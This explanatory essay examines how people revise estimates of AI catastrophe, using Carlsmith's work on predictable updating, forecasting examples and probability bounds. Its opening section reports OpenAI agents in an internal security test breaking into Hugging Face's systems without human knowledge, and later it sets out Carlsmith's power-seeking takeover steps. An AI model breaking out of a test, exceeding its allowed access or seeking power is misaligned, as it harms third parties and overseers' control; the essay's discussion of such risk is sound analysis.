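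In *AI*, baronca describes once thinking it ridiculous that an AI in a laboratory test might decide to escape. baronca's view changed after news that a group of OpenAI's agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI researchers described the incident publicly at Black Hat, a security conference, baronca reports.

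By then the author had also used the latest models a great deal. They seemed expert in nearly every subject, and their answers seemed more thoughtful and ethical than most people's. This experience had convinced the author that AI was very capable, but not that extinction or a serious loss of control was likely in the next few years. The incident involved other systems, but the report of it changed how the author interpreted these conversations. The author decided that the good behaviour of public models depended on fragile safeguards and gave an illusion of safety.

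The author read about the incident but did not witness it, so the account is better evidence for the effect of a vivid, real event than for the effect of hands-on use. In the terms of the laboratory research, it is a description of something other people experienced. It also resembles the evidence that the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration said would change their minds.

The author credits the incident's vividness for the change in estimate, but the incident was also evidence. It suggested that capable agents might ignore instructions, that OpenAI had not known what its agents were doing, and that governments might have less time to respond than the author had assumed. Any of these could raise a conditional estimate even if the incident had not been vivid. The author now considers a serious loss of control the default outcome if society does not respond, but still thinks society will more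 likely than not avoid it. The author gives no new number, so we can't tell how far the estimate moved.

How much the incident should change anyone's mind depends partly on how surprising it was. Citing METR's report, Newport (2026) explains in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that OpenAI had run many hundreds of agents at once on the same servers. He adds that other commentators had noted the model was reportedly tuned to cooperate, which would make the messages between agents less surprising. A reader who pictured a few agents spontaneously organizing themselves might therefore become more alarmed than the details justify.

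*Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) describes a second writer's similar reaction to the same news. The writer was visibly shaken on learning of the incident in late July, and was especially struck that the agents had acted without any human knowing. A commenter on the first account said a METR report about Anthropic had affected them the same way. All three changed their views after reading about something AI systems had done. But people who read the same reports and felt no different had little reason to write about it, so we can't tell from these accounts how often such news changes a reader's mind.

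## When a larger update from direct contact is consistent

The language models of 2023 were about as capable as Carlsmith had expected, but when he first used one, part of him reacted as if to a fire alarm. Someone who already believes a forecast of AI progress should learn little from seeing it come true, so a large rise in their catastrophe estimate needs an explanation. *Predictable updating about AI risk* is mainly about whether such a rise can be consistent. A rise can be consistent if it is small, or if the person learned something they did not expect. Someone who can foresee a large rise should already have a higher estimate.

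### Today's estimate and later ones

The argument depends on the rule of probability that a person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If that average were higher, they would already have reason to raise today's estimate.

People can still predict the direction of their next change of mind, though this is sometimes taken to mean that they shouldn't be able to. Carlsmith gives the example of someone about to open a newspaper that will settle whether Donald Trump has won an election. If they are 99% sure that he has, they should be 99% confident that their estimate is about to rise to 100%. They can't raise it in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero, and the average of the two outcomes, weighted by probability, is still 99%.

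*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) explains that less certain forecasts work the same way. In January 2022, forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. If he was the favourite, the next piece of news was more likely to be good for him than bad. Suppose good news would raise the estimate to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely, the expected estimate is still 60%. A forecaster who records many small rises in a row may therefore have made no mistake.

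A risk estimate with a deadline can instead fall steadily. If a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 were spread evenly over the years from 2021, each uneventful year would lower the estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Slow learning can also look predictable. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Basil Halperin noted that rational learning about a slowly changing process can produce a long series of revisions in one direction. For example, someone who doesn't know whether fast AI progress is a lasting trend or a lucky streak might become slightly more worried with each strong new model. The rise would look steady in hindsight, but the person could not have counted on it beforehand.

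Growing worry is therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning. Lewis says it takes a long record of forecasts on many questions to tell whether a forecaster updates too slowly. No one has such a record for AI catastrophe.

### From 18% to 50%

Carlsmith asks readers to imagine giving an 80% chance that GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023, will be alarmingly capable. The two people in the table agree on that probability but differ in their conditional estimates of catastrophe.

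| | If the model is alarmingly capable (80%) | If it is not (20%) | Overall estimate now |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| Second person | 20% | 10% | 18% |

The first person's overall estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. They will probably become more worried, since there is an 80% chance that their estimate will rise by 8 points. But there is also a 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points, so the expected change is zero.

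The second person's 18% is also consistent, as long as 20% is their real estimate for the case where the model is alarmingly capable. Suppose they said 20% because such a model was far off and hard to picture, and they say 50% when they meet it. If all they have learned is that the model is alarmingly capable, they have given two different answers to the same question. Had they known how they would react, they would have said 42% from the start.

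A bet shows what this inconsistency could cost. The second person agrees to sell a ticket for $30 if the model turns out to be alarmingly capable, and the ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. At 20% the ticket is worth $20 to them, so they expect a profit of $10. Once they have seen the model, they think the ticket is worth $50 but still have to sell it for $30. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting the winnings.)

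However, people who use a new model usually learn more than how capable it is. They may also see it deceive someone or refuse to. A person who says 20% could consistently end up at 50% in as many as 40% of the cases in which the model is alarmingly capable, if their estimate falls to zero in the rest of those cases. So a jump from 18% to 50% does not prove that someone was inconsistent. They would be inconsistent if they kept an estimate of 18% while expecting the model's capability alone to raise it to 50%.

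### How large a rise a person can expect

The rule on averages also limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose someone's estimate is *p*, and they see a chance *q* that it will later be at least *x* times as high. Because no estimate can be below zero, the average of their later estimates is at least *q* × *x* × *p*. That average has to equal *p*, so:

*q* ≤ 1/*x*

Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore see at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. A sceptic who finished the 2023 adversarial collaboration at the sceptics' median of 0.12% should have seen at most a 0.6% chance that their estimate would ever reach the concerned group's median of 20%.

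The limit is much stricter for very low estimates. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at about one in five million. Raising that estimate to 1% would be a 50,000-fold increase, so the chance of doing so should be at most 1 in 50,000. Someone with Thorstad's estimate who thought GPT-6 was more likely than not to be impressive could not consistently move to 1% because of its capability alone. But Thorstad also doubts that anyone is in a position to estimate AI risk sensibly, and the limit doesn't apply to someone who rejects such numbers altogether, because they have no estimate to raise.

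The same arithmetic applies to people who are waiting for experts to take the argument seriously. Suppose someone would put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% if a leading scientific journal published the case for it, and they think there is a 10% chance of that happening. Then their estimate should already be at least 0.1%.

The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 99.99% likely gives safety a 0.01% chance, and should see at most a 1% chance that their probability of safety will ever rise to 1%.

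Large falls in a low estimate can be much more likely than large rises. A reader of the essay gave the example of a person at 10% who has a 60% chance of falling to 5% and a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. The average is still 10%, although the estimate will probably halve. This asymmetry, which the reader found strange, makes sense because halving the estimate raises the chance of safety only from 90% to 95%. By the same formula, the chance of such a small rise can be as high as 90/95, or about 95%.

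Even a rise that someone thought unlikely may be reasonable, because unlikely things happen. A person whose estimate is 5% should give at most a 10% chance that it will later reach 50%. If many people's estimates independently rose that much, it would suggest that their earlier estimates were too low. But everyone who tried GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 used the same model and heard much the same news, so a single surprise could have raised all their estimates.

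A shift in opinion towards the people who were already worried also doesn't show that they had the right estimate. Lewis imagines ten events that each have a 90% chance of happening, and a forecaster who says 99% for all of them. If nine happen, opinion will have moved towards this forecaster nine times out of ten. Yet the forecaster scores worse overall than the people who said 90%, because the one miss lowers the forecaster's relative score by more than the nine successes raise it.

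### An estimate of 5% and what it implied

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reached his estimate of about 5% by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumed that the earlier steps had come true:

- It becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy and persuasion (65%).
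- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still attractive to use (40%).
- Some of these systems do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
- The loss of control is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The last five numbers multiply to about 8%, so Carlsmith was committed to being about 92% confident of avoiding this kind of catastrophe if the AI in the first step arrived. He gave up that confidence when he more than doubled his overall estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought in 2021 that there was less than a 50% chance that his estimate would double. He thinks he may have received enough worrying evidence in between, or that his first estimate may have been wrong.

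Carlsmith had warned of a likely cause in the 2021 report, which is that people may find it hard to imagine updating on the truth of the earlier steps. For example, someone judging the third step is supposed to imagine a world that already has these systems and strong reasons to build more. If they instead give the number that feels right in today's world, it may be too low. The second person in the GPT-6 example makes this mistake when they say 20%.

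His estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Someone who follows the rule can't expect to keep swinging like this. If their estimate is 1%, they should think there is less than a 1% chance that it will rise to 10%, fall back to 1% and then rise to 10% again.

Katja Grace suggested to him that people may be able to hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind at different times. If so, a chat with a new model might raise someone's estimate by reminding them of reasons they already had. The higher estimate would be no better informed than the lower one unless the person also remembered their reasons for doubt.

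In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that AI would destroy humanity's future. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligent AI safe, and wrote that thinking it through in detail had made him more pessimistic. He did not attribute this change to using a new model, so detailed thought about a plan can apparently also make a danger seem greater.

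### When worry should rise for a time

Usually, people should expect new evidence to support what they already think is true. Carlsmith gives the example of a scientist who doesn't believe in God but can't rule out that God will appear before her in a tower of flames. Each moment that this doesn't happen should make her very slightly more confident that God doesn't exist, so she should expect to think God even less likely by the end of her life. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should expect to become less worried as safety research succeeds or AI progress stalls.

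Grace's river example is an exception. The passenger's estimated chance of dying will rise from 8% to 10% if they pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign. At the start they are 92% confident that they will survive, but also 80% confident that they will soon be more worried. This is consistent because there is a 20% chance that they will see a sign, which would reduce their estimate to zero.

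Similarly, a person who thinks that advanced AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe should expect to become somewhat more worried as long as progress doesn't stall, and then less worried once the AI has arrived and done no harm. In another of Grace's examples, someone plans a long drive at 3 pm, and there is a 10% chance that the trip will fall through. Their estimated chance of having a car accident that day should rise slightly as the hour approaches and the trip is still on, then fall as they drive, because less of the journey remains.

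These examples work only if people can't judge the size of the danger early. If the passenger could hear a large waterfall from a mile away, silence at the one-mile point would be reassuring and could cancel out the missing sign. Carlsmith expects at least some early clues about AI, so it is unclear how long worry should keep rising.

The rise is also limited, since evidence of capability alone can't raise anyone's estimate above their conditional estimate. If a passenger's estimate jumps from 8% to 50% as they pass the point where the sign would be, they must have noticed something else about the river or been wrong about it before. At 8%, they should have given at most a 16% chance to their estimate ever reaching 50%.

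### Whether to trust the later reaction

If someone says 20% now but expects to say 50% in front of a model, at least one of the numbers is wrong, but the rule does not show which. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a fear of flying, who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. They should not raise their estimate today to match, because they have good reason to think the later one will be distorted.

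Even so, Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more than his present self about AI, partly because his future self will have seen more. He also thinks some things need to be realized as well as believed. Young men who volunteer for a war may say that the trenches will be terrible and some of their friends will die, but they don't fully grasp this until they are there. A journalist may know the exact number of casualties, but he would trust a soldier at the front to know what a casualty means.

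The war example supports his view less than it may seem to, because the soldier has learned how bad a death is, not how many people will die. A catastrophe estimate is a probability, and a better sense of how terrible the outcome would be is no reason to raise it. Contact could also change how someone feels without changing their estimate, which would leave no inconsistency to explain. This may partly describe the writer who felt AI risk "in my bones" in 2026, since that writer gave no new number.

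Realization could still correct an estimate that was too low because the person had been unable to picture the danger. Carlsmith had this difficulty. While working at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, he asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing everyone, and the colleague answered "whirling knives". He later realized that he had also failed to imagine talking to a capable AI, although he had already used Apple's voice assistant, Siri. But the 1982 experiments on imagined events suggest that picturing an event can also mislead.

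Closeness can also make people too calm, because they get used to new abilities quickly. Carlsmith describes sitting in the same old apartment while an AI passes a two-hour coding interview in four minutes, and feeling that this can't be the frightening thing he had in mind. That feeling could be mistaken, but it could also be right, since some achievements, such as winning at chess, turn out to be weaker evidence than people expected. He argues that anyone who treats their future fear as evidence has to treat their future calm as evidence too.

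One reader of the essay objected that a future self can't pass anything back to the present. The reader argued that a prediction about how one will feel comes entirely from what one knows now, so a person might as well rely on that knowledge directly. The reader also argued that gut feelings were never supposed to follow the rules of probability, that anyone can refuse the bet, and that nobody has a set of probabilities for every possible future.

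Refusing the bet avoids the loss, but the two numbers still conflict. The point about present reasons is stronger. Expecting to be afraid is useful evidence only if the fear is likely to depend on how dangerous the thing is. Nervous flyers can compare their fear with the safety record of aircraft and see that the fear is a poor guide to the danger. No one can make that comparison for AI catastrophe, so Carlsmith's trust in his future self is a judgement call, as he says himself.

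Carlsmith agrees that real people don't have a complete set of probabilities. Someone pressed for the chance that the next US president will be a potato might say 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> and, a moment later, 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. The second number is ten billion times as high, but it would be silly to accuse them of ignoring the rule. He also warns against keeping a new estimate low to stay consistent with an old one. If someone whose estimate was one in five million now thinks the risk is 20%, they should say "oops" and give the new number. The rule is therefore most useful before someone uses a new model, when they can still ask what they would think if it did what they expect.

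Another reader tried this in October 2023 in *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, which lists developments they expected by the end of 2024 and how each should affect their views. They thought AI agents might well be acting online by then, expected to find this worrying, and tried to take account of that in advance. They also decided that they should be slightly less worried if agents were still as poor as in 2023. But they described most of the changes in words such as "small" or "medium", so no one can check whether the possible rises and falls balance. They also worried that committing to these reactions could make it harder to respond properly to what actually happened.

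Research on the description–experience gap can't settle which estimate to trust. Someone whose estimate jumps when they see what they expected may have given the text too little weight before, or may be giving what they saw too much weight now. Researchers can't tell which without knowing the true probability. In experiments on belief updating, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that participants reacted too little to new signals when they judged the underlying state of things, and too much when they revised forecasts of future outcomes. If this carries over to AI, a chat with a model might change a user's view of what the model is like too little and their forecast of catastrophe too much.
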